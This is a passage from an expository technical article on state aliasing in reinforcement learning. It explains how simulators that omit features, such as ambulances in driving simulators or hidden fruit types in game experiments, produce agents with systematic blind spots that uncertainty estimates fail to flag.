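# State aliasing as a cause of blind spots in simulator-trained agents

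## How a simulator can turn two situations into one state

State aliasing occurs when different situations reach an agent as the same state, so that it cannot respond to them differently. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that learned to drive a car in a simulator without emergency vehicles. When an ambulance approaches on a real road, the agent's state is the same as it would be without the ambulance, so it keeps driving when it should pull over.

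Engineers train agents in simulators because real experience is slow to gather and sometimes dangerous. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a driving agent on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days, on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Simulators reach such speeds by leaving things out. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produces no camera images and represents another car only by its size, location, orientation and velocity. Most such omissions are harmless. The colour of the car in the next lane, for example, doesn't affect how the agent should drive. But an omission causes trouble when the missing feature changes what the agent should do.

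### States, values and the Markov property

Agents of this kind learn by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) sets out the standard definitions in a form still in use. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one.

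A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The Markov property means that the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. A noughts-and-crosses board satisfies it because the order in which the players made their marks does not affect what can follow.

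Many learning methods estimate Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and adjusts it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small step size. The bracketed term is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the old estimate. In an MDP, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the Q-values of the best policy, and the agent can then take whichever action has the highest estimate. But because there is only one estimate per state and action, two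 situations that share a state also share their estimates.

Real agents rarely receive the whole state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and a rule that links each state to the observation it produces. The world still moves from state to state as in an MDP, but the agent sees only the observations. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent looking for a printer in a building where two places both look like "hall" but require different moves. A memoryless policy, one that chooses its action from the current observation alone, does badly there. If it always makes the same move in a hall, it needs infinitely many steps on average to reach the printer. Its best option is to choose at random, going east with a probability of about 0.6 and west with about 0.4. They give two names for this problem, "hidden state" and "perceptual aliasing",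 the second of which comes from Whitehead and Ballard.

### The map from real states to simulator states

The real state is a full description of the agent's situation, including features the agent cannot represent. Nobody writes this description down, but it is useful to reason as if someone had. The agent trains and acts on the simulator state, a coarser description built from the simulator's features. A map φ assigns to each real state the simulator state that represents it. Deng, Li and Hanna (2026) use such a map in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* to study robots trained in deliberately crude simulators.

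In the simplest case, φ only deletes features. If the real state is (x₁, x₂, h) and the simulator has only x₁ and x₂, then φ(x₁, x₂, h) = (x₁, x₂), and h is the hidden variable. State aliasing means that φ(s) = φ(s′) for two different real states s and s′. The four rows below are an invented example with two visible features and one hidden one.

| Real state | Vehicle behind | Crossing ahead | Ambulance? (hidden) | Simulator state | Right action |
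|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | clear | no | (large, clear) | keep driving |
| 2 | large | clear | yes | (large, clear) | pull over |
| 3 | large | pedestrian | no | (large, pedestrian) | stop |
| 4 | large | pedestrian | yes | (large, pedestrian) | stop |

Without the ambulance column, four rows become two. Rows 3 and 4 merge harmlessly, since the car should stop for the pedestrian either way. Rows 1 and 2 require different actions, but the agent can learn only one for the merged state. That state is a blind spot because the learned action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states it represents. A memoryless policy π acts on φ(s), so if φ(s) = φ(s′), then π(φ(s)) = π(φ(s′)), however long the agent trains in that simulator.

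Merging situations also tends to break the Markov property. Suppose that vehicles further back have been pulling aside for the last ten seconds. This changes the odds that the large vehicle is about to overtake at speed, but the simulator state (large, clear) does not include it. Deng and colleagues point out that, in general, once φ discards details, the next simulator state depends on earlier states and actions as well as the present ones. The same agent can therefore face an MDP in the simulator, where there are no ambulances and the listed features are the whole situation, and a POMDP on the road. A policy with memory could in principle pick up the clue from the traffic behind, but it could not learn what the clue means in a simulator without ambulances.

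### Three ways to lose a distinction

A simulator can turn two situations into one state by leaving out what distinguishes them. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) built a simulator called Gigapixel whose state contains only boxes for road users and obstacles, lines for the map, and the states of the traffic lights. They acknowledge that it cannot capture debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting. Their agent later drives from real camera images, which do show a wet road, but its training on those images does little to restore the distinction. The researchers freeze the planning part of the network and train the image-processing part so that each real photograph produces the same internal features as Gigapixel's rendering of that scene. A street has the same rendering in rain and sunshine, so this training pushes photographs of the two conditions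 towards one internal state.

A smaller omission of the same type appears in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). The researchers trained agents on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy them. The map stores yield signs and stop signs as a single item, a "stop line". Because yield signs are far more common in Tartu, the researchers treated every stop line as a yield line and set no penalty for crossing one. They then tested the agents in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator that enforces stop signs, and reviewed 117 violations. In 62 per cent of them, the agent drove through when there was no other vehicle it needed to deal with, as one may at a yield sign. In 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The agents apparently made no use of the stop lines, since hiding the lines in 63 staged encounters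 changed the yielding behaviour in only one. The missing penalty is a more direct cause of the violations than the merged map entry, but the merged entry is the main reason the designers gave for leaving the penalty out.

A simulator can also contain a distinction that is left out of the agent's inputs. Every road user in Gigaflow has a destination and a driving style, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues withhold both from the other agents because a real driver would not know them either. Sisask and colleagues give each simulated car its own tyre friction, with a coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3, and its own steering and acceleration gains, which multiply the agent's commands by 0.9 to 1.1. The agent receives none of these numbers. Varying the gains without revealing them helped, because without that variation the agents steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.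 Gigaflow's agents do receive the handling characteristics of their own vehicle, so the same variable can be visible to the agent in one simulator and hidden in another.

The sensor may also be unable to register the difference. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention lidar, which measures distance with laser light and captures three-dimensional shape but no colour, and cameras, which capture colour but not three-dimensional shape. In Tartu, the perception software on the real vehicle does not tell pedestrians from vehicles, so Sisask and colleagues removed the object's class from the simulated inputs as well. Size and speed usually still indicate the class, but they help less with an ambulance. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that cannot distinguish an ambulance from a big white car.

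The remedy depends on the cause of the aliasing. An engineer can add ambulances to a simulator or another number to the agent's inputs, but changing the simulator will not make a lidar detect colour.

### Wrong parameters and noisy sensors

Most work on moving agents from simulation to reality addresses what Deng and colleagues call parametric mismatch, in which the simulator and the world have the same states and actions but some of the simulator's numbers are wrong. If a robot arm weighs 5 kilograms and the simulator sets its weight at 4, every real position of the arm still has its own simulator state, but the arm moves differently from what the agent learned to expect and may overshoot or fall short. Engineers can weigh the arm and correct the number, or train the agent across a range of weights. Aliasing cannot be fixed by correcting a number, because the state (large, clear) has one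 future when the vehicle behind is a delivery van and another when it is an ambulance, and no single setting of the transition function is right for both.

Friction can involve either a parameter error or state aliasing. A simulator that uses a single, incorrect friction value for dry asphalt has a parameter error. If friction varies from street to street and none of the agent's inputs reflect it, friction is a hidden variable, and the icy street and the dry one are aliased.

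Sensor noise makes one real state produce many different readings, and repeated readings often help to recover that state. Aliasing makes many real states produce the same reading, so repeating it adds no information. The distinction is less clear in real hardware. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out that real noise is often correlated over time and dependent on the state, as when a depth camera loses data at the edges of objects. When a sensor makes the same error in the same place every time, the effect is close to that of a missing feature.

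### Where surveys of the reality gap put it

The "reality gap" usually means all the differences between a simulator and the world. A survey by Aljalbout and colleagues for the 2026 *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems* sorts these into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. It does not list state aliasing separately, but parts of it fall under dynamics, in an entry for unmodelled effects such as wear and heat, and under perception, in an entry on oversimplified environments. The survey's formal definition can also miss aliasing. It assumes that the simulator and the world share one set of states, and it measures the perception gap as the average difference between the observations they produce from the same state. Suppose that the real car's software reports an ambulance as a large box, exactly as the simulator would report a van. The observations agree,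 so the perception gap is zero, but the car still fails to pull over. The survey recommends starting with a simulation that represents all variables relevant to the application, but this requires already knowing which variables are relevant.

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) classes missing information as incomplete perception, a POMDP problem, and separates it from noise, low resolution and errors in the transition function. In this account, however, the simulator supplies the complete state and the real sensors lose some of it, which describes the lidar better than it describes a simulator without ambulances. *Physical AI* (2026) includes categories that fit such a simulator. It separates a dynamics gap caused by wrong parameters from one caused by a missing mechanism, and it adds a distribution gap that shows up as failures on unseen objects and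 layouts.

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies and warn that testing can create false confidence when a simulator is more benign than reality and fails to expose the real system's faults. For example, if a car is trained in a simulator that doesn't distinguish ambulances from other vehicles, tests in that same simulator cannot show that the car fails to yield to ambulances. The agent's own uncertainty is not a reliable warning either. Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that methods for estimating uncertainty assume the agent's representation is sufficient, and so can report high confidence exactly where a feature is missing.

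Cases of state aliasing differ in whether the agent met both of the merged situations during training. The Tartu agents drove cars with strong steering and cars with weak steering under the same description, and learned from the results of both. An agent trained without ambulances meets the second situation only after deployment. The training weight is the share of training visits to a merged state in which the hidden variable takes a given value. This weight is zero for "ambulance present", so the agent learns the best action for a road without an ambulance. When each situation has a weight above zero, the agent learns from a mixture, and the action it settles on may suit both situations, one of them or neither.

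## The ambulance missing from the driving simulator

The missing ambulance is the simplest case of a training weight of zero. Ramakrishnan and colleagues introduced the example in 2018 and wrote that the agent would "confidently keep driving", because it has no knowledge that the simulator and the road differ.

In the 2020 version by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the ambulance looks to the agent like a big white car. If the simulator has plenty of those, the agent sees the ambulance as a state it has visited thousands of times and handled well. An engineer could program the agent to slow down in states it had never visited, but that would help only if the ambulance resembled nothing in the simulator.

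The group has given different reasons for the confusion. In MIT CSAIL's article *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”* (2019), the car lacks the sensors to tell the two vehicles apart. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) assume that the agent can perceive many features but learns to ignore the ones that made no difference in simulation. Such a car may detect flashing lights with its camera and not respond to them, but it could learn to do so without a new sensor.

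### What the agent learns

In this example, the map φ is many-to-one because it sends both "big white car behind, road clear" and "ambulance behind, road clear" to the same simulator state.

Some invented costs show what follows from this.

| Action | Clear road | Ambulance behind |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 |
| Pull over | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the encounter ends after one action, so that each Q-value is the reward for that action. Both estimates start at 0, and the step size α is 0.1. Each time the agent pulls over in the simulator, it receives a reward of −1, and its estimate for pulling over moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards −1. After 50 tries, that estimate is about −0.995. The estimate for continuing stays at 0 because the reward for continuing is always 0 in the simulator. The agent therefore learns to continue, which is the right choice in every encounter the simulator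 can produce.

On the road, the agent makes the wrong choice in every ambulance encounter and receives a penalty of 100, when the penalty for pulling over would have been 1. The error is systematic because the same real situation always produces the same action. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) describes such agents as acting as if the missing feature had some assumed value. An agent that can't observe colour, for example, may act as if everything were green. The driving agent acts as if every large vehicle were something other than an ambulance.

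### When a state counts as a blind spot

To define a blind spot, Ramakrishnan and colleagues introduce an oracle, meaning a person or a better-equipped system that sees the real state and judges the agent's actions. Its judgement is a function A(s, a), which equals 0 if action a is acceptable in real state s and 1 if it is not. Write π for the policy learned in the simulator and z for a simulator state. Then:

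z is a blind spot if there is a real state s with φ(s) = z and A(s, π(z)) = 1.

The formula printed in both the 2018 and the 2020 paper omits the condition φ(s) = z, although the sentence explaining the formula includes it. Without that condition, a single ambulance anywhere in the world would mean that every state in which the agent keeps driving counts as a blind spot, even an empty road at night.

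Whether a state is a blind spot depends on the learned policy and the oracle's tolerance as well as on the simulator. In their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues call an action acceptable if its Q-value in the real environment is within some margin δ of the best action's. In the table, continuing falls 99 short of the best action when there is an ambulance, and pulling over falls 1 short when there isn't. With δ = 5, an agent that always continues has a blind spot, but one that always pulls over does not. An oracle that accepts only the best action would find a blind spot in both agents, since neither action is best in both situations.

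Because one bad real state is enough to make a simulator state a blind spot, a single unacceptable action proves that the blind spot exists, but no number of acceptable actions can rule it out. MIT CSAIL describes a car that drives alongside large vehicles many times without any complaint from its supervisor, then receives one complaint when the vehicle is an ambulance. A majority vote over those labels would classify the state as safe. Even a more careful reading of the labels could miss the blind spot, because the data may not include an ambulance. If one large vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance, a thousand independent encounters have a 37 per cent chance of including none.

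### Why the simulator gives no warning

An engineer might hope that the agent would show some sign of trouble before it leaves the simulator. The 2019 paper says only that the simulator "lacks signals of such failures", but it is possible to work out why. Let h be the hidden variable, with h = 0 for no ambulance and h = 1 for an ambulance. Let x be the features the agent receives, and suppose that they are sufficient for predicting ordinary traffic. In the simulator h is always 0, so the probability of the next features x′ and reward r is:

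P(x′, r | x, a, all earlier steps) = P(x′, r | x, a, h = 0)

The right-hand side depends only on x and a, so the coarse features are Markov inside the simulator. A record of earlier steps could not improve the agent's predictions there.

Tests for missing information can't detect this problem when they are run in the simulator. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) developed a test that can be run without knowing the hidden states. It compares two estimates of a policy's value. One builds on the value of the next observation, which is sound only if observations are Markov, and the other averages the rewards that actually followed. The researchers proved that the two estimates agree exactly in every MDP and almost always differ in a broad class of POMDPs. In the simulator without ambulances,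 the estimates would agree because nothing is hidden there, but that result would not show whether anything is hidden from the agent on the road.

The agent's prediction errors are no more informative. In the table, the agent predicts a cost of 0 for continuing and 1 for pulling over, and it incurs exactly those costs. In unpredictable traffic, individual predictions will still be wrong, but the errors can average out to zero. If ambulances sometimes appeared, the same state and action would have a cost of 0 on some occasions and 100 on others, and that spread would at least be visible in the training records.

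Another common check is to train several copies of the agent from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Here each copy can learn the same values from the same simulator, so all of them continue, and their agreement is no evidence that continuing is safe. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that, for predictive models in general, methods of this type measure how far the copies scatter but leave out any error they share. They fitted a group of neural networks to an artificial curve and found a region where the predictions were systematically wrong but the estimated uncertainty about the model stayed low.

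Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured something close to the ambulance problem. They trained three copies of a model to predict how a T-shaped block moves when a simulated robot pushes it, using data in which friction never changed. Then they made the floor slippery partway through a run, so the block slid on instead of stopping. The error in the block's predicted position grew to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement between the copies fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm set to go off in 5 per cent of normal runs went off in only 2 per cent of the slippery ones. A change in the lighting, which had no effect on how the block moved, raised disagreement more than any of the physical changes.

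The slippery floor is only partly a case of missing information. A separate classifier could often tell from the same three image frames that the floor had changed, but the copies made almost no use of the block's motion. Khan and Šiljak suggest that the copies didn't need to learn to use it, since friction was constant in training and the current frame and action nearly determined what came next. This resembles the 2019 account of an agent that can sense an ambulance but ignores it. The experiment covers one task with three copies, each trained for much less time than the published model they were based on. However, that model also ignored the block's motion.

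Looking for unusual inputs doesn't solve the problem either. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper that an outlier detector needs the features that make a case unusual, which the agent lacks. A detector that uses only size and position can't distinguish the ambulance from other large vehicles. According to the 2019 paper, a detector given many more features would also flag harmless novelties, such as trees of a colour that never appeared in training. The lighting change caused a similar problem for Khan and Šiljak.

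Comparing predictions with what happens next can work better. When Khan and Šiljak compared each prediction with the frame that followed, the gap between them roughly doubled on the slippery floor. But this check needs data from the changed world, and it works only if the mistake changes something the agent observes. A car that blocks an ambulance may detect only a large vehicle that stays behind it for a while. The delay harms the patient, but the car doesn't receive a reward of −100.

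### More simulation

Ramakrishnan and colleagues claim that an agent that cannot distinguish the two states can't learn to act optimally in both, however much simulated experience it gets. The arithmetic above supports this claim for a fixed simulator and a fixed set of features. More training brings the estimate for pulling over closer to −1 and leaves the estimate for continuing at 0, so the agent still compares values that are accurate for the simulated road rather than the real one.

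This is a practical concern now that so much simulation is available. Sisask and colleagues cite a Gigaflow result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, defined as collisions or departures from the road. Rowe and colleagues found that their driving agents kept improving in proportion to the amount of training. These are real gains in ordinary driving, but an agent could score perfectly on both measures without ever encountering an ambulance.

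A different simulator can help. *Simulation-based reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving* (2019) reports a small example, in which researchers first trained driving policies in two simulated towns where every road marking was a double line. On real footage, the policies did not respond to single lines. Adding maps with single-line markings fixed the problem. More hours in the original two towns presumably would not have fixed it, because those towns had no single lines.

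To fix the blind spot for ambulances, the simulator must contain them and the agent must receive some feature that sets them apart. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) meets much of the first requirement. It joins a traffic simulator to CARLA and generates emergency vehicles that run red lights and squeeze between queues. At its higher emergency levels, other drivers change lanes to clear the way, or pull over and wait until the vehicle has passed. But CARLA offers no vehicle subcategories for the object-detection labels, so the benchmark labels an ambulance as a "Car". A perception system that learned its categories from those labels would have no separate one for ambulances, and a driving agent that relied on its output would still be unable to tell them from other cars.

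Gigapixel, with its plain boxes, has a similar gap. So does the renderer in *Pictura* (2026), which shows the scene from the driver's position but leaves out appearance entirely. Adding ambulances to such a simulator without a label or flashing light would make the hidden variable vary during training. The agent would then learn from a mixture of penalties, but it still could not choose a different action for each situation.

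### Retraining on real roads

When the features are insufficient, Ramakrishnan and colleagues advise against letting the car learn from its mistakes on the road, warning that the result could be "costly and dangerous". Ambulances and big white cars share one merged state, so an update changes the agent's action for both. If complaints about ambulances are frequent enough to change that action, the agent will also pull over for every big white car. If they are too rare, it will keep blocking ambulances. The researchers prefer to leave the policy unchanged and train a second model to predict which states are blind spots, so that the car can ask a human in those states.

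The value of this advice depends on the penalty for the cautious action. In the table, an unnecessary stop has a penalty of only 1, so an agent that retrained itself to pull over every time would be slow but safe. On a motorway, stopping without cause may lead to a crash, so suppose the penalty is 50. Neither action is then tolerable in both situations. If a supervisor who can see the ambulance names the right action, and asking adds a penalty of 2, the total is 2 on a clear road and 3 with an ambulance, far less than the 50 or 100 the agent would otherwise risk. With the original penalties, however, always pulling over has a lower total than asking.

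Asking the supervisor works because they can see the variable hidden from the agent. The agent still can't tell when it needs help, so someone would have to answer a query about every big white car that the second model flagged. The method also assumes that blind spots tend to occur with features the agent observes, such as size or colour. The human must also respond in time, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that real corrections would arrive late because human reflexes are slow. This delay is a problem when the vehicle behind is travelling fast.

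### How far the definition reaches

The definition of a blind spot doesn't account for frequency. Suppose that one large vehicle in ten is an ambulance outside a hospital, and one in ten thousand on a country lane. The average penalty for continuing is 10 per encounter outside the hospital and 0.01 on the lane. The definition counts both states as blind spots and doesn't rank them. On the lane, pulling over every time would incur a penalty of 1 per encounter, a hundred times the average penalty for continuing. The agent is therefore already taking the best single action available to it there, but the state still counts as a blind spot.

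Taken literally, the definition may make nearly every state a blind spot. For almost any ordinary road state, one can imagine a real situation, such as a hole in the road just out of view, in which the usual action would be unacceptable. In practice, the list of blind spots stays manageable because an oracle has time to judge only a limited number of encounters, so the common errors tend to appear first. The definition helps determine whether harm is possible, but deciding where to direct a supervisor's attention also requires estimating how often the harm would occur and how bad it would be.

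The 2019 paper instead defines blind spots as regions of real states in which the agent's action is worse than the best one by more than a threshold ε. By that definition, the road with the ambulance is a blind spot and the clear road is not. This locates the error more exactly, but an agent that can't tell the two roads apart can't use it to decide when to ask for help. The agent can recognise a blind spot under the 2018 definition, but that definition also includes the clear road.

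The 2018 definition also covers errors that don't involve merging, because it requires at least one bad real state, and that state may be the only one that maps to the simulator state. The researchers who fixed the single-line markings came across such an error. They rewarded their agent for following straight lines between checkpoints, and on one bend they had placed the checkpoints so far apart that the line crossed the kerb. The agent learned to drive over the kerb in simulation, and the researchers noticed when the real car did the same. The reward was wrong for that bend, so the agent could make this mistake without confusing two situations. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues list incorrect models of reward and of transitions as other sources of blind spots.

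The oracle's labels can help separate the two causes. At the kerb, the learned action is always unacceptable, so a corrected reward and more training can fix it. With the ambulance, the same action in the same simulator state is sometimes acceptable and sometimes unacceptable. If the oracle judges consistently, its labels can vary like this only when different real situations share that state.

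## Two games with a feature hidden from the agent

In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested their account of blind spots on two simple video games, Catcher and FlappyBird. They trained an agent on one version of each game and then ran it on a changed version, the target game, which stood in for the real world. Each target game added a hazard that never occurred in training and did not appear in the agent's state. The hazard's training weight was therefore zero, as it was for the ambulance.

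### Catcher

In Catcher, a fruit drops from a random point along the top edge of the screen, always vertically and always at the same speed. The agent tries to catch it with a paddle, which it can move left, move right or keep still. Its state consists of three numbers:

[x_p, x_f, y_f]

Here x_p is the horizontal position of the paddle, and x_f and y_f are the horizontal and vertical positions of the fruit. The training reward is W − |x_p − x_f|, where W is the screen width, so the reward is highest when the paddle is directly under the fruit.

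The left half of the target game is identical to the training game. In the right half, some of the fruit is bad. The reward for a bad fruit is |x_p − x_f|, which grows as the paddle moves away from it, and the agent receives a further −100 whenever the paddle is directly underneath. The type of fruit is hidden from the agent, because a good fruit and a bad one in the same place give it the same three numbers.

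Suppose, for example, that the screen is 20 units wide, the paddle is at position 12, and a bad fruit starts to fall at position 16. The paddle moves one unit per step, and the fruit takes ten steps to land. In training, the agent learned that getting closer to the fruit raises the reward, so it moves right four times and then waits.

| Step | Distance from fruit after the step | Reward if the fruit is good | Reward if the fruit is bad |
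|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | −100 |
| 5 to 10 | 0 | 20 each | −100 each |
| Total | | 194 | −694 |

The agent moves into the worst position on the screen and stays there, because staying still under a fruit was the best action in training. Moving left at every step would have earned 95 from the bad fruit.

An agent that can't distinguish the two types of fruit can never play optimally, but it could learn a much safer policy than this one. Suppose 80 per cent of the fruit on the right half is good. Waiting directly underneath earns an average of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4 per step, while waiting one unit to the side earns 0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 1 = 15.4. Waiting to the side is better whenever more than about 1 per cent of the fruit is bad. An agent trained on the mixture could therefore learn to stop just short of every fruit on the right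 half. The large penalties result from the absence of bad fruit in training as well as from the missing feature.

### FlappyBird

In FlappyBird, the agent flies a bird through the gap between an upper and a lower pipe. It can either make the bird go up or do nothing and let gravity pull it down. Its state has five numbers:

[y_t, y_b, y_a, v_a, Δx]

The five features are the heights of the top pipe, the bottom pipe and the bird, the bird's velocity, and its horizontal distance from the pipes. In training, the agent loses 10 points for a crash and gains 10 for a successful pass, with a bonus of 0.1 for flying above a certain height. Some pipes are high and others low, so the agent learns to stay high and swoop down when it needs to.

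In the target game, pipes are made of steel or copper, but the agent cannot observe the material. In the designers' story, copper pipes close to the ground can cause a heavy wind, so the bird should approach them low. For these pipes, the agent receives 0.1 for flying below a certain height and −100 for flying high. Steel pipes follow the same rules as in training.

As the bird approaches a low copper pipe, the agent receives the same five numbers as it would for a steel one. It keeps the bird high, which earned a small bonus in training, and receives a penalty of 100 points. It then lets the bird drop, passes through the gap and collects 10 points. The agent can therefore get past the pipe, the main measure of success in the training game, and still incur a penalty ten times as large as the reward.

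Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the damage by comparing an agent that never asked for help with one that asked an oracle for the best action at every step. They tested both agents with a strict oracle, which accepted only the best action, and a lenient one, which rejected only more serious mistakes. The agent that never asked scored about −319 in the strict condition and −316 in the lenient one, while the agent that always asked scored about 12.7 in both. The agent that never asked got no advice from either oracle, so the difference between its two scores is probably just variation between runs.

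The gap of roughly 330 points is a little more than three penalties of 100, so its size depends heavily on a number the designers chose. With a penalty of 10 and the same flying, the agent that never asked would have scored about −20. The designers also attached the penalty to the behaviour that training rewarded, which made a large loss almost certain before the experiment began. The two games show that the mechanism works as described, but not how often it occurs elsewhere or how much harm it does.

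### Predicting the errors from the side of the screen

It was less obvious in advance whether the agent's visible features could reveal where it would fail. The researchers collected a limited number of labels from the oracle, used a statistical method to reconcile the contradictory ones, and trained a classifier to predict blind spots.

They reported the classifier's performance as an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1. In Catcher, with randomly chosen states and the strict oracle, the classifier scored 0.994 on states that were not in its training data. The three visible numbers were therefore almost enough to identify every blind spot, even though none of them describes the type of fruit.

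This is weak evidence about the world because the designers tied the bad fruit to one side of the screen. Moving towards the fruit is always right on the left half, but wrong on the right half whenever the fruit is bad. Under the strict oracle, the blind spots are therefore almost exactly the states in which x_f is on the right half, so the classifier only had to learn one threshold on x_f. A comparable driving task would keep every ambulance in the eastern half of the city and give the car its own longitude. The method needs some correlation between blind spots and visible features, and in Catcher that correlation is about as strong as it could be.

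A classifier can score highly without being able to recognise a bad fruit. One bad real state is enough to make a blind spot, so the classifier is also correct to flag a good fruit on the right half. If bad fruit could fall anywhere, nearly every state would be a blind spot. A classifier that flagged everything would then score close to 1, and the agent would have to ask about every fruit.

The result also depends on how the researchers chose the states. They acknowledge that a person would not give feedback on states picked at random. When the labels came from watching an expert play or from correcting the agent during play, scores on unseen states under the strict oracle fell to between 0.45 and 0.48. Labels from play cover only the states the player reaches. For example, an expert moves away from a bad fruit early, so it provides no labels for the states right beside the fruit, where the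 agent will end up.

With the lenient oracle, even random sampling scored only 0.700 on unseen states. That oracle flagged only the worst 5 per cent of possible mistakes in Catcher, which left fewer blind spots to learn from. The classifier must also learn how close to a possible bad fruit is too close, because knowing which half of the screen the fruit is on is no longer enough.

In FlappyBird, the agents that used a classifier to decide when to ask did far worse than the one that always asked. Five of the six versions scored between −125 and −198. The sixth scored −373, which was worse than never asking. In that version, the agent learned from an expert's demonstrations, and the lenient oracle then reviewed each point where the agent would have acted differently. The oracle accepted the agent's actions at the start of the approach to a copper pipe, so the agent didn't ask for help there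 and ended up flying high.

### An agent with less training

The 2018 experiments assumed that the agent had learned the best possible policy for the training game. In their 2020 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues dropped this assumption and repeated the Catcher experiment with an agent that had only limited training. This agent disagreed with the expert's demonstrations more often, so the classifier flagged more states as blind spots. The agent asked for help on 51.2 per cent of steps, up from 28.8 per cent, and its reward rose from 44.9 to 53.9.

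Most of that improvement probably came from asking more often. Many of the extra questions were unnecessary, but a real supervisor would still have had to answer them. Poor training didn't reliably make the agent cautious. When the expert's demonstrations were also imperfect, the agent asked on only 9 per cent of steps and its reward was 17.7.

The researchers also found that the worst possible reward for agents that never asked for help was higher with limited training. A fully trained agent always heads for a bad fruit, while one with less training sometimes stays still or moves away, which is better than getting closer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this an artefact of the game and its reward. In Catcher, the right response to a bad fruit is the opposite of the learned one, so almost any lapse helps. A poorly trained driver would be unlikely to pull over for an ambulance by mistake.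 Still, the result illustrates how more training in the wrong simulator can make an error more consistent.

### Tests outside games

In 2019, MIT CSAIL described self-driving cars and robots as the next step for this work. In the group's paper that year, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained an agent to change lanes on a simulated three-lane highway with cars and trucks, then tested it on a version that also had ambulances. The agent's inputs included the position of the nearest ambulance in each lane, but it had learned to ignore this information because there were no ambulances in training. Its reward fell as the share of states with ambulances nearby increased, although part of the drop was because those states were harder for any driver.

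The researchers also trained a model to decide when the agent should hand control to a simulated human driver. The model came close to the best possible hand-off policy, but its inputs gave the ambulances' locations directly. The researchers acknowledge that performance depends on how closely the available features correlate with the errors. They write that if a noisy feature could predict only 30 per cent of ambulances, the model could learn to hand over control in those cases. The other 70 per cent would remain a problem, which neither Catcher nor the highway game was designed to test.

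*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* reports a 2021 experiment in which human participants had two minutes to memorise three dishes and then prepared 25 orders in a mock kitchen where the salt and sugar looked the same. About 24 per cent of their actions were errors. They confused salt with sugar in 7.23 per cent of all actions and made other mistakes, such as forgetting an ingredient, in 16.78 per cent. The researchers describe the salt and sugar errors as consistent and systematic, as state aliasing predicts, but about 70 per cent of the errors had other causes.

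Those other errors made the cause harder to identify. The researchers used a statistical model to infer which ingredients each participant could not tell apart, based on that person's actions. It found the exact answer about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for a random guess. The participants had not trained in a simulator, so the kitchen experiment tests what happens when people can't distinguish two situations, but not how an agent learns the wrong action.

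None of the papers in this series tested a physical robot or a real car. In 2020, the group still listed real users, driving and robotics as future work. In 2026, Deng and colleagues at a different laboratory tested physical walking robots that had trained in simulators that didn't model legs or joints.

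## A corridor with two identical-looking places

In the ambulance example and the two games, the agent met only one of the merged situations during training. An agent that meets both can still learn the wrong behaviour, but its experience then contains evidence that they were merged. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) studied this case in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* and named the problem perceptual aliasing.

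### A robot that attends to two blocks

Most learning programs of the time received a complete description of their small worlds, which for a table of blocks meant every block and its relation to the others. The number of possible descriptions grows roughly as the factorial of the number of blocks, and most of the detail is irrelevant to the task. Whitehead and Ballard instead gave a simulated robot two markers, each able to point to one object at a time. The action marker set where the robot would grasp or put down a block, while the attention marker only collected information. The robot's entire input was 20 bits, covering a few facts about each marked object, such as its colour and the number of blocks stacked on it, and some general facts, such as which colours were present in the scene.

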